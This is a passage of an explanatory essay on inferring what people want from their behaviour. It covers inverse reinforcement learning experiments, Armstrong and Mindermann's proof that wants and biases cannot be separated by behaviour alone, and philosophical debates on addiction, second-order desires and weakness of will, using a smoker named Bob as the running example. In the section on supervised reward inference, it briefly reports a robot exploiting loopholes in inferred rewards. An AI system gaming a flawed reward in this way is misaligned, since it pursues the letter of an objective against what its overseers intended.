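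A limit proportional to the error can still be very high. Suppose a person has four possible actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, but the observer assumes a factor of 0.99. The formula then allows a gap of up to 400 between the model's predictions and the person's behavior. With a gap of just 5, the model would typically give the person's actions less than a hundredth of their true probability.

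Their experiments were more reassuring. In three small grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava in between and a 30% chance of going astray at each step. Some underestimated that chance and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in estimating what the goal was worth.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were expert pilots would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the observer's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, and the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate. But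 the observer had to infer only one number in each of these tests, so there was little room for rewards that cancel.

### Biases that reveal more

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a person's bias can also help an observer learn what she wants. In one of the paper's grids, a person can walk around a hole to a reward of 4 or take a nearer reward that may be worth 1 or nothing. A rational person always goes for the 4, so her behaviour never shows what the nearer reward is worth. A short-sighted person doesn't see the 4, and goes to the nearer reward only if it is worth something. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted can therefore learn more from her than from the rational person.

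Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. With records of 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds were more informative about the reward function than perfect rationality, at least when the irrationality was set to its most revealing strength. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the observer did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer typically gave these drivers' true preferences a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a guess.

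This advantage depends on knowing about the bias. When the observer treated biased people as noisily rational, she sometimes did worse than if she had never watched them. But she could avoid this without knowing the exact bias. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, was often much better than assuming no bias. An observer of smokers may therefore gain a good deal by allowing for present bias, even if she can't measure it precisely.

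All these people were simulated, because researchers can't score an inference without knowing what the person really wants. This problem affects the whole field. If researchers ask people to report their rewards, they have to assume something about how biased the reports are.

### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn a person's bias instead of choosing one in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns wants into actions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce that person's behaviour.

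Data alone can't settle both what people want and how they choose, so inferring both requires further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks, or that the person is close to rational. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations by a simulated person on grids of 14 by 14 squares. In the version with known rewards, the observer knew them for 7,000 demonstrations and had to infer them for the other 1,000. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and people who were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, with and without random noise.

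| Method | Share of the possible reward recovered, on average |
|---|---|
| Network assumes that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Network assumes that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Network learns the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Network learns the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Network learns the bias, with neither assumption | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation assumes that people are perfectly rational | 71.9% |

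Learning the bias recovered about 7 to 10 percentage points more than assuming noisy rationality. Without either extra assumption, it recovered almost nothing.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed by how much reward they lost by using a network at all. When the person was rational, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the networks that learned the bias recovered only 87–89%. The exact calculation recovered about 96% from hyperbolic discounters, even though it was wrong about how they chose. But it recovered less than 9% from people who were noisily rational, which is why its average is so low. Being wrong about noise did far more harm than being wrong about present bias, at least on grids where most people still ended up near the best square.

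In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the model of how people choose and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. On the same kind of grids, it recovered nearly all the reward from every kind of simulated person. They also tested it on a robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a destination. The demonstrations only reached towards the destination and never touched the object, yet a robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots trained to imitate the demonstrations got no closer to the goal than where they started.

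The method needs many correct answers to learn from. For the robot, it used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states in each. To train such a network on smokers, somebody would first have to label thousands of them with what they really want. Where the labels didn't cover everything the robot might try, the inferred rewards sometimes had loopholes that the robot exploited. The people whose wants the method infers must also behave like those in the training examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on bias assumes a person's policy stays fixed, which rules out someone who is still learning.

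### Ninety-nine dull days

More data of the wrong kind can favour the wrong model. Suppose that Grace spends 99 days revising a dull subject and sits an exam on day 100. A model in which she enjoys revising predicts that she will revise every day, and it is right 99% of the time. A model in which she revises in order to pass is right on all 100 days if every detail is correct, but on only about 90% of them if it wrongly predicts that she will take every tenth day off. An observer who then picks the model with the better record will wrongly conclude that Grace enjoys revising.

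The problem remains even if the models use probabilities. Suppose the first model gives revising a 99% chance each day, while the second gives a 94% chance to whatever Grace does that day, including sitting the exam. The first model makes the whole record nearly twice as likely as the second does, so Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the first.

The mistake shows when Grace's situation changes. If the university offers to waive the exam, the first model predicts that she will keep revising, and an assistant that relied on it might find her another textbook. But Grace would take the waiver and stop revising. An observer can guard against this mistake by giving extra weight to the few predictions that differ between the models, such as what she does when offered a short cut.

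Many records of behaviour contain few such moments. Websites often record a short stretch of many people's lives rather than a long stretch of one person's. In a sample of one random day from each of a thousand students like Grace, about 990 of the days would include revision. Online records may also include her reading the course notes but not the exam, which she sat in a hall.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

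Engineers and economists rely on these methods despite such problems. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL. Researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The model must have been wrong about drivers in places, but its recommendations still improved route quality by 16–24%.

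Route planning tolerates some errors in the model of the driver. The app recommends roads in the same network its driving data came from, so many errors in the inferred rewards cancel, as they did when Frank's observer kept using 0.91. Engineers can also compare its suggestions with the routes people then take. They don't need to know whether drivers like a scenic road or merely put up with it.

Economists often use an inferred reward function to predict the effects of policies that haven't been tried. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers inferred what car buyers want from their choices under that tax, then calculated how people would fare under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off. Nobody had observed Danes choosing under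 such taxes, and buyers pay for a car now but use it for years, so the result could be sensitive to the assumed discount rate. The theorems show that a good fit to past purchases can't rule out a large error, though not that the conclusion is wrong, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with several discount rates.

The theorems are least relevant where the failures depend on bizarre rewards, and requiring correct inferences for most plausible people would be easier to meet than requiring them for everyone. But an observer can misread Bob even if his rewards are ordinary. If a craving makes him smoke most of the time when he doesn't want to, then Bob, who is not unusual, breaks the condition that people take the best action most often.

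## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

An observer who suspects that Bob smokes against his own wishes cannot learn both his wants and his biases just by watching him. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that she needs further assumptions. Even if she knew what Bob would do in every possible situation, she could not tell from that alone what he wants.

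### The proof

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a behavioural model as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π. A perfectly rational person's p turns R into the policy that earns the most reward, while a present-biased person's p may turn the same R into a different policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to recover both p and R. Different pairs of p and R can produce the same policy, just as rectangles of different widths can have the same area, so the observer can't work out R from the policy alone.

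We can pair any reward function R, such as one that makes Bob detest smoking, with a behavioural model p that produces Bob's actual policy π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π, so the pair fits everything Bob does. Because this works for every R, his behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. This is the full proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial.

They show, using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an assistant does, Bob might have wants for which he loses at least half as much as he would from the worst possible mistake. Suppose smoking is worth +1 to Bob and abstaining −1, or the other way round. If the assistant guesses wrongly, he loses 2. If it tosses a coin, he loses 1 on average in either case, and no other policy has a better worst case.

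### Four accounts of Bob

Suppose that Bob has one choice to make every evening, whether to smoke, and that he always smokes.

| Account of Bob | Value of smoking (abstaining is worth 0) | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and likes smoking | +1 | Takes the option worth most | Buying him cigarettes |
| Perfectly anti-rational, and hates smoking | −1 | Takes the option worth least | Keeping cigarettes away from him |
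| Indifferent, and acts by rote | 0 | Smokes whatever it is worth | Nothing makes any difference |
| Present-biased, and values his health | +5 now, −8 later | Halves anything that comes later, then takes the option worth most | Helping him to stop |

All four accounts predict with certainty that he will smoke tonight, so by Bayes' rule, watching him smoke for even a thousand evenings wouldn't change the odds between them. Gul and Pesendorfer would regard them as a single theory, but an assistant can't act on all four at once.

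### Why new situations don't help

Changing the journey times helped show how much the driver on the coast road valued the sea view. That worked because the observer assumed he always took whichever road was better for him, so his wants had to explain every choice. If she doesn't know how he chooses, she can explain a surprising choice by revising her behavioural model instead of her estimate of his wants.

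Suppose she asks Bob at breakfast whether he wants cigarettes that evening, and he says no. The account on which he is rational and likes smoking still fits if we add that he dislikes ordering cigarettes in the morning. We can explain anything else he does in the same way. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever action Bob takes in each situation and 0 to all the others, he counts as perfectly rational. If we reverse the signs, he counts as perfectly anti-rational. The account on which he acts by rote only needs a longer list of what he does.

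The present-biased account can also fit whatever Bob does. If he refuses a contract that would fine him for smoking, we can call him naive about temptation, and if he signs, we can call him sophisticated. If he does something neither type would do, we can add another bias. Willingness to sign such a contract separates present-biased smokers from consistent ones only if we assume that consistent smokers don't want to be fined.

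### Christiano's easy problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that more data would not be enough. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because real observers have neither the table nor the computing power, but he thinks even this version is far from solved.

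Christiano argues that to do better than Bob, an assistant has to know which parts of his behaviour to leave out, so he calls the model of Bob's mistakes "the main affair". In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but an assistant with a perfectly accurate model of Bob would only learn to do what Bob does, including buying the cigarettes. Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

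An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that a model can predict what people will do without learning what they want. One network recovered almost none of the reward because it had neither of the extra assumptions, but it predicted the simulated people's moves best. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it predicted a rational person's moves 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from near-rationality. It was also the best predictor for the other eleven kinds of simulated person.

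### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often face this sort of ambiguity. Every recorded sunrise is consistent with the theory that the sun will rise until next Tuesday and then stop. We reject that theory because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. The same principle seems like it should rule out a behavioural model that lists Bob's actions and ignores what he wants.

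Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory doesn't solve the problem. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose the shortest program for Bob's complete policy is a million characters long, and that applying a behavioural model to a reward function takes another 50. Any pair of model and reward function that fits Bob must then be at least 999,950 characters long, because otherwise adding those 50 characters would give a shorter program for his policy. To build the rote account, we take the program for the policy, add an instruction to ignore the reward function, and set that function to zero everywhere. If these additions also take 50 characters, the rote account is within 100 characters of the simplest possible pair. The accounts on which Bob wants everything he does, or hates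 everything he does, need only a few more instructions.

Reversing an account is just as cheap. For any behavioural model p, let −p be the model that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair fits Bob exactly as well as the original. If the sensible account is that Bob wants to be healthy and often fails, then two extra minus signs give us a Bob who wants to be ill and often fails at that.

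Two cancelling minus signs in a physics theory would do no harm, because the theory would make the same predictions. But an assistant takes only the reward function from the pair and combines it with its own planning, so it keeps one minus sign and loses the other.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the rote account, which runs about as fast as any program for Bob's policy. Requiring the behavioural model and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow an account in which Bob acts by rote on weekdays and at weekends wants whatever he does, because this splits the complexity between the model and the reward function.

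The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Bob is the single character 0. Their results therefore hold only for languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but this does little to weaken their results, because we would already have to know which account was sensible to design a language that favours it.

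### Is the sensible account really more complicated?

So far, the argument shows only that the absurd accounts are about as simple as any other, not that they are simpler than the sensible one.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some behavioural model makes any reward function fit any policy | Proved |
| The rote account is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits | Proved for languages in which basic operations are short |
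| Reversing both parts of a pair hardly changes its complexity | Proved for the same languages |
| The sensible account is clearly more complicated than the absurd ones | Conjectured |

Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for the conjecture. One is that a sensible account has to describe people's biases in great detail, which the rote account leaves out. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to state how susceptible each person is to this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

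People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of gambles sometimes changed their minds after hearing the opposing argument. A sensible account of what someone wants must therefore include judgements that their behaviour doesn't settle. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

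These are good reasons to think that the sensible account is complicated, but Bob's behaviour is complicated too. The shortest description of every move a chess program would make is probably the program itself, including how it scores positions and searches for moves. If people are like this, the shortest description of Bob's behaviour already contains his wants and biases. The rote account would have to contain them too, with a few characters added, so the sensible account would be the simplest.

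Armstrong has since restated the argument in terms of information. According to *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021) illustrates this with a woman who bids for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. She bids €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. She bids €10 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, and €10 less if he has just mentioned 0.

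The bidder may prefer milk chocolate and suffer from anchoring, which pulls her bids towards a figure she has just heard. Or she may be rational, prefer milk chocolate and enjoy naming a figure close to the one she heard. She may even prefer dark chocolate, if hearing the auctioneer say "sweet" adds €10 to her bids for milk and hearing him say "sour" takes €10 off her bids for dark. There are six such combinations, and an observer can't tell from her bids which one is correct.

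That calculation doesn't resolve the point about chess. Many combinations of goals and methods would also produce the chess program's moves, but the shortest program may contain only one of them. Whether the same is true of people depends on how brains work. The conjecture is plausible, since there was no evolutionary pressure to keep wants and reasoning neatly separate, but it is unproven. Even if it is false, the reversed account of Bob is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, and a change of programming language could remove that difference.

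The bidder also shows why the contrived accounts seem much more complicated than they are. Suppose we let her choose which number the auctioneer mentions. If she enjoys naming figures near that number, she should choose 0, because she could then have that pleasure at a lower price. If she chooses 40 instead, we can still call her rational by adding that she enjoys naming her true valuation when asked for a number. This explanation sounds desperate only because we assume that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and have no such peculiar pleasures.

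### How people read one another

Most of us can tell roughly what other people want, and we often agree about it. The theorem applies to us too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we did not get from observing behaviour. These assumptions, which they call normative, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives examples of how what we know or assume about people's preferences helps us infer what they want. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that he hates anchovies, it is more likely that he misread the label. De Font-Reaulx is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion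 in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy.

As De Font-Reaulx says, this kind of reasoning helps reduce the ambiguity, but it assumes that people generally act, and form new wants, in ways that serve their more basic wants. We also have to learn that Ben hates anchovies, perhaps from the face he made the last time he ate one, and that inference needs an assumption too.

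Our agreement with one another is good evidence that we share assumptions, but weaker evidence that they are right. Two people with the same prejudice about smokers will agree about Bob. Shah and colleagues got good results by assuming that people are close to rational. That assumption rules out the anti-rational Bob and makes the rote one unlikely, but it also favours the Bob who likes smoking over the one who values his health.

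### Words, brains and evolution

Bob can tell his doctor that he wants to stop, but speech counts as behaviour in the theorem, so Bob's policy already includes everything he would say. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares the problem to listening to a dishonest politician, whose speeches are actions rather than reliable reports of what he thinks. An observer must assume that Bob's statements are at least partly sincere to use them as evidence of what he wants.

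That assumption may not need to be elaborate. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, we give a computer a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias. The computer learns roughly what we mean by a preference and can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that it might be enough to tell a system that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. Language models make this more plausible than it was in 2020. The language model in Gelpí and colleagues' experiments could list sensible hypotheses about what a diner wanted, presumably because it had learned from what people write about such things.

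In the pessimistic scenario, wants and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A computer could then agree with us about every labelled example and still get the next case wrong. This could happen with Bob's craving, since people who speak the same language and have read the same books disagree about it.

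Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both depend on the same wants, but not always on the same biases. For example, people give less weight to the future when they act than when they say what they approve of, so the difference could reveal a bias. This might reduce the number of examples we have to label. But the comparison works only if people have the same wants when they act as when they judge, and behaviour can't establish that either.

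Evidence about how people reason is more promising, because the theorem concerns only what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is even better. Her action is the same in both cases. But if we could follow her reasoning, we could see whether she looked at the cards or at her opponent, and whether she bet because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

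We would still have to know which part of her brain represented the cards. Armstrong's follow-up, *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, separates knowing how a mechanism works from knowing what its parts mean. Suppose a complete wiring diagram shows two modules feeding into a third that selects actions. We could label the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, without changing the diagram. To choose between the labels, we have to add assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Most people would accept that assumption without argument, but it would not tell us what to call a craving, which can last for decades and also come and go within minutes.

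If we called a behaviour a mistake whenever it failed to do what natural selection shaped it to do, we would be assuming that people want what evolution favoured, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false. By that standard, a couple who use contraception are making a mistake. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, and adds that this isn't the answer we are looking for. Some apparent biases may still be sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy in the environment of our ancestors.

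### From is to ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of a problem raised by the philosopher David Hume, who argued that facts about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be. In their comparison, Bob's behaviour is the "is" and his reward function is the "ought".

The comparison is not exact. If preferences are states of mind, then what Bob wants is a fact about him that his behaviour alone doesn't settle, but other evidence could help. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) makes a stronger claim, closer to Hume's, that no amount of data about what people choose can tell us what they ought to choose. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Spizzirri argues that assuming people have a utility function, and using the data only to estimate it, "relocates" the gap because that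 assumption is itself a normative commitment.

Hume's problem arises for Bob once the facts are known. No discovery about how his craving works would settle whether to count it among the things he wants, just as agreeing about everything in his mind did not settle it for the two mentalists.

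## Which of two conflicting desires is the person's own?

If facts about Bob's craving can't settle whether it counts as one of his wants, perhaps his attitude to it can. He might hate the craving, welcome it or never have thought about it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such attitudes make one desire more truly a person's own than another.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt started the argument in 1971 with his essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Gary Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982), along with his own 1975 reply. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as smoke, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire.

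In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to know what their craving feels like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may even make sure that he can't. Wanting to have a desire is therefore different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt is mainly interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

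Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

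Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug. But he thinks the unwilling addict makes his desire to abstain more truly his own by siding with it, and can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own. The willing addict has adopted his craving. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely, but lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

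Frankfurt was trying to explain freedom and moral responsibility, not to work out what would be good for an addict. Still, his distinction suggests that we could choose between the rival accounts of Bob by finding out which desire he wants to act on and counting that one.

### What gives a higher desire its authority?

Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. If Bob wants to smoke and also wants not to act on that want, he has two conflicting desires, and we still need a reason to give the second one priority. He might not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton about those desires. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

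Frankfurt had foreseen this objection and argued that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no question remains about whether he wants to want to want it. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't give the last desire any authority. If commitment is what matters, Bob could simply commit himself to not smoking, and the levels of desire would be unnecessary.

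Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some value in what they desire but want it more than they think it is worth, as Bob may with a cigarette.

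In Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and aims that he would, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", describe as making up a good life. Values have an authority that desires lack because nobody can step back from all of his values at once. Bob can reject one of his values only by relying on others. He doesn't need second-order desires to do this, since people usually ask what is worth doing, not which desire they want to move them. If Bob decides he should stop, he will also want that decision to move him, but only because he has already judged that stopping is better.

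On this account, an appetite can be the person's own. We value meals partly because we get hungry, and Watson suggests that we would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced food. He also mentions the pleasure of smoking after a fine dinner, which baffles anyone who has never craved tobacco. So one way to find out whether Bob values smoking is to ask whether he would miss the craving if it went away.

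Bob's answer could depend on when we ask him. Watson accepts that a desire can distort someone's judgement while it lasts, so Bob may sincerely think a cigarette worthwhile when there is an open packet in front of him, though he thought otherwise an hour before. Upbringing can also produce something that looks like a value. A man taught that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving his wife even though he sees no reason to stay. For Watson, the guilt alone does not mean he values the marriage.

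### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Frankfurt and Watson identify people with what they endorse. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, argue against this using the hero of Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards helping a slave escape as stealing, and Jim's owner has never done Huck any harm. Huck thinks it over, finds no excuse for helping Jim and decides to turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and may as well give up trying to be good.

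Most readers think Huck's kindness shows what he really wants. But if a person's own desires are the ones they endorse, Huck is really on the slave owner's side and his kindness is a lapse. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia because he acts rightly against a mistaken judgement.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that how much credit Huck deserves depends on why he gives way. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was just squeamish about seeing a man in chains, in which case he deserves little. On Arpaly's preferred reading, Huck has spent days talking to Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he saw Jim as less than human. Arpaly compares Huck to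 a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. The student's behaviour is a better guide to his values than the views he preaches.

This gives some support to judging people by their choices, but the choice alone is not enough. Huck's failure to turn Jim in fits both Bennett's reading and Arpaly's, and we need the apology and the conversations to decide between them. Similarly, we would have to know how Bob's smoking relates to the rest of his life. Arpaly and Schroeder care about how deep a motive lies and how well it fits the person's other beliefs and desires.

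*Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, by Rudy-Hiller, describes a more detailed test from Chandra Sripada. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, would try to keep wanting it if the desire faded, tends to judge it good, and is happy or upset depending on how it fares. People can be wrong about what they care about. In Sripada's example, a man with a puritan upbringing condemns sexual pleasure and believes he cares about sexual propriety, but he is only repeating what he was taught. The test also supports Frankfurt's view of the addicts. Sripada's *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) notes that neither addict controls what he does, but they differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are.

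Real addicts are harder to classify. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that Sripada's account makes people who are struggling to recover responsible for their relapses. This might happen because, as Rudy-Hiller points out, even an unwilling addict could be said to care about the pleasure the drug brings. Arpaly and Schroeder's later book, *In Praise of Desire*, has a similar problem. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that an addict who wants drugs far more than he wants to do right should count, on their theory, as a thoroughly bad person. But we think somewhat less badly of someone who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of someone who does it to watch football.

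Our own values may also influence which desire we attribute to the "real" person. Philosophers usually discuss an addict who craves heroin but rejects the craving. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reverses the case with Sandra, who is averse to heroin but rejects her aversion. If people's desires were their own only when they endorsed them, we should be as ready to dismiss Sandra's aversion as not her own as we are to dismiss the addict's craving. Anyone who is less ready to dismiss the aversion may be judging by which desire they themselves approve of.

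The same could be true of Huck, since modern readers approve of helping Jim. We can check this against another of Arpaly's examples, people who hold liberal views but cross the road when they see someone of a different race. If Huck's actions reveal his real values, theirs may reveal that they are racist. A reader who accepts the first conclusion but resists the second needs to explain the difference.

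### Does the smoker only think he wants to stop?

Bryan Caplan argued that addicts could stop but prefer not to, and he also offers a reason why they say otherwise. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), Caplan attributes much talk of self-control problems to social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. A drunk who has lost his family can keep drinking whatever he says, but he gets some pity if he says he was a fool and horrified looks if he says he likes whiskey better than his wife and children.

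Alexander replies that people also struggle with themselves when there is nobody to impress. He has tried methods for overcoming procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters don't usually eat cupcakes as soon as they are alone. This is good evidence that many people aren't lying. But Bob could still be mistaken. He may prefer to smoke and sincerely believe that he doesn't, just as Arpaly's student wrongly believes that he is selfish.

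Alexander thinks the dispute over whether Bob wants to smoke is only about which of his preferences to call real. One side holds that he wants to stop and that his unconscious mind takes over his actions. The other holds that he wants to smoke and that his conscious mind misleads him about it. Both sides agree about what each part of his mind does. The label can still matter for policy, because a person's votes and other choices can suggest different policies. Alexander's example is a wealthy woman who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car.

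Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason and respond to morality, but that would also mean siding with Huck's decision to turn Jim in. The two theories also imply different things about what would end the conflict. Rudy-Hiller imagines someone who has kept kosher since childhood and suddenly realises that the rules mean nothing to him. If Bob's wish to stop smoking is a mistake of this kind, he could discover that, give up making resolutions and enjoy his cigarettes. He couldn't make that discovery if he really does want to stop.

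### Choosing against one's better judgement

Another possibility is that nobody freely does what they think is worse. Socrates believed this, and the English philosopher R. M. Hare gave a modern argument for something close to it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Weakness of Will*. Hare held that judgements such as "I ought to stop smoking" are meant to guide conduct, so they must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only an instruction to oneself, such as "Let me stop", can answer that question. Someone who sincerely judges that he ought to stop must therefore accept the instruction, and Hare thought anyone who accepts it will obey if he can. On this view, a smoker who lights up while saying he shouldn't is either insincere or unable to stop.

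When people say they want one thing but do another, Caplan would explain the conflict as insincerity. Heyman (2017) describes how the same reasoning leads others to explain it as inability. They assume that nobody willingly does what they think is worse, so addicts who say they want to abstain but relapse must be using drugs compulsively. British clergymen argued similarly more than 400 years ago, when they called drunkenness a disease that robbed people of reason.

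Everyday life suggests that people can sincerely decide against doing something and then do it without being compelled. The American philosopher Donald Davidson describes a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway, and it would be odd to call him compulsive. Watson explains such cases by a gap between what people value and what moves them, but admits that this doesn't distinguish weakness from compulsion, because both involve such a gap. Evidence about incentives helps distinguish the two. The employees who stopped smoking when paid to were evidently able to stop, even if some had previously smoked against their better judgement.

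Bob's judgement might also change at the crucial moment. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* presents Neil Levy's theory, modelled on drug addiction, that weak-willed people's judgement shifts. Sripada argues instead that the mind has a separate faculty of will. Researchers could look for shifts by asking smokers, as they light up, whether smoking is the best thing to do. If a smoker says yes then and no an hour later, his judgement has probably shifted. If he says no as he lights up, he is either acting against his judgement or saying what he thinks he ought to say.

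People can also reach an outcome they don't want without any weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Warren Quinn in which a man wears a device with 1,001 settings. He receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he can never turn it down. Each step adds negligible pain, so it seems worth taking, but he may eventually be in such agony that he would give up the whole fortune to return to zero. Similarly, if no single cigarette does noticeable harm, Bob could judge each one worth smoking and still regret having smoked them all.

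If preferences are just choices, Bob can't smoke against his preference. Weakness of will can then show up only as a conflict between choices, such as refusing a cigarette at breakfast and smoking one in the evening. A man who gives in every time and has stopped making plans to resist makes the same choices as a man who is happy to smoke. Hausman's view leaves more room for weakness of will, since Bob may prefer to smoke while thinking it the worse option.

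Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, or being disposed to try to get it. If only attraction matters for well-being, a smoker who lights up out of habit, without enthusiasm, may gain nothing from getting what he wants. But a smoker who hates his addiction may still find cigarettes very attractive, so this distinction wouldn't always favour the desire he endorses.

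### Hugh, Iris and Joel

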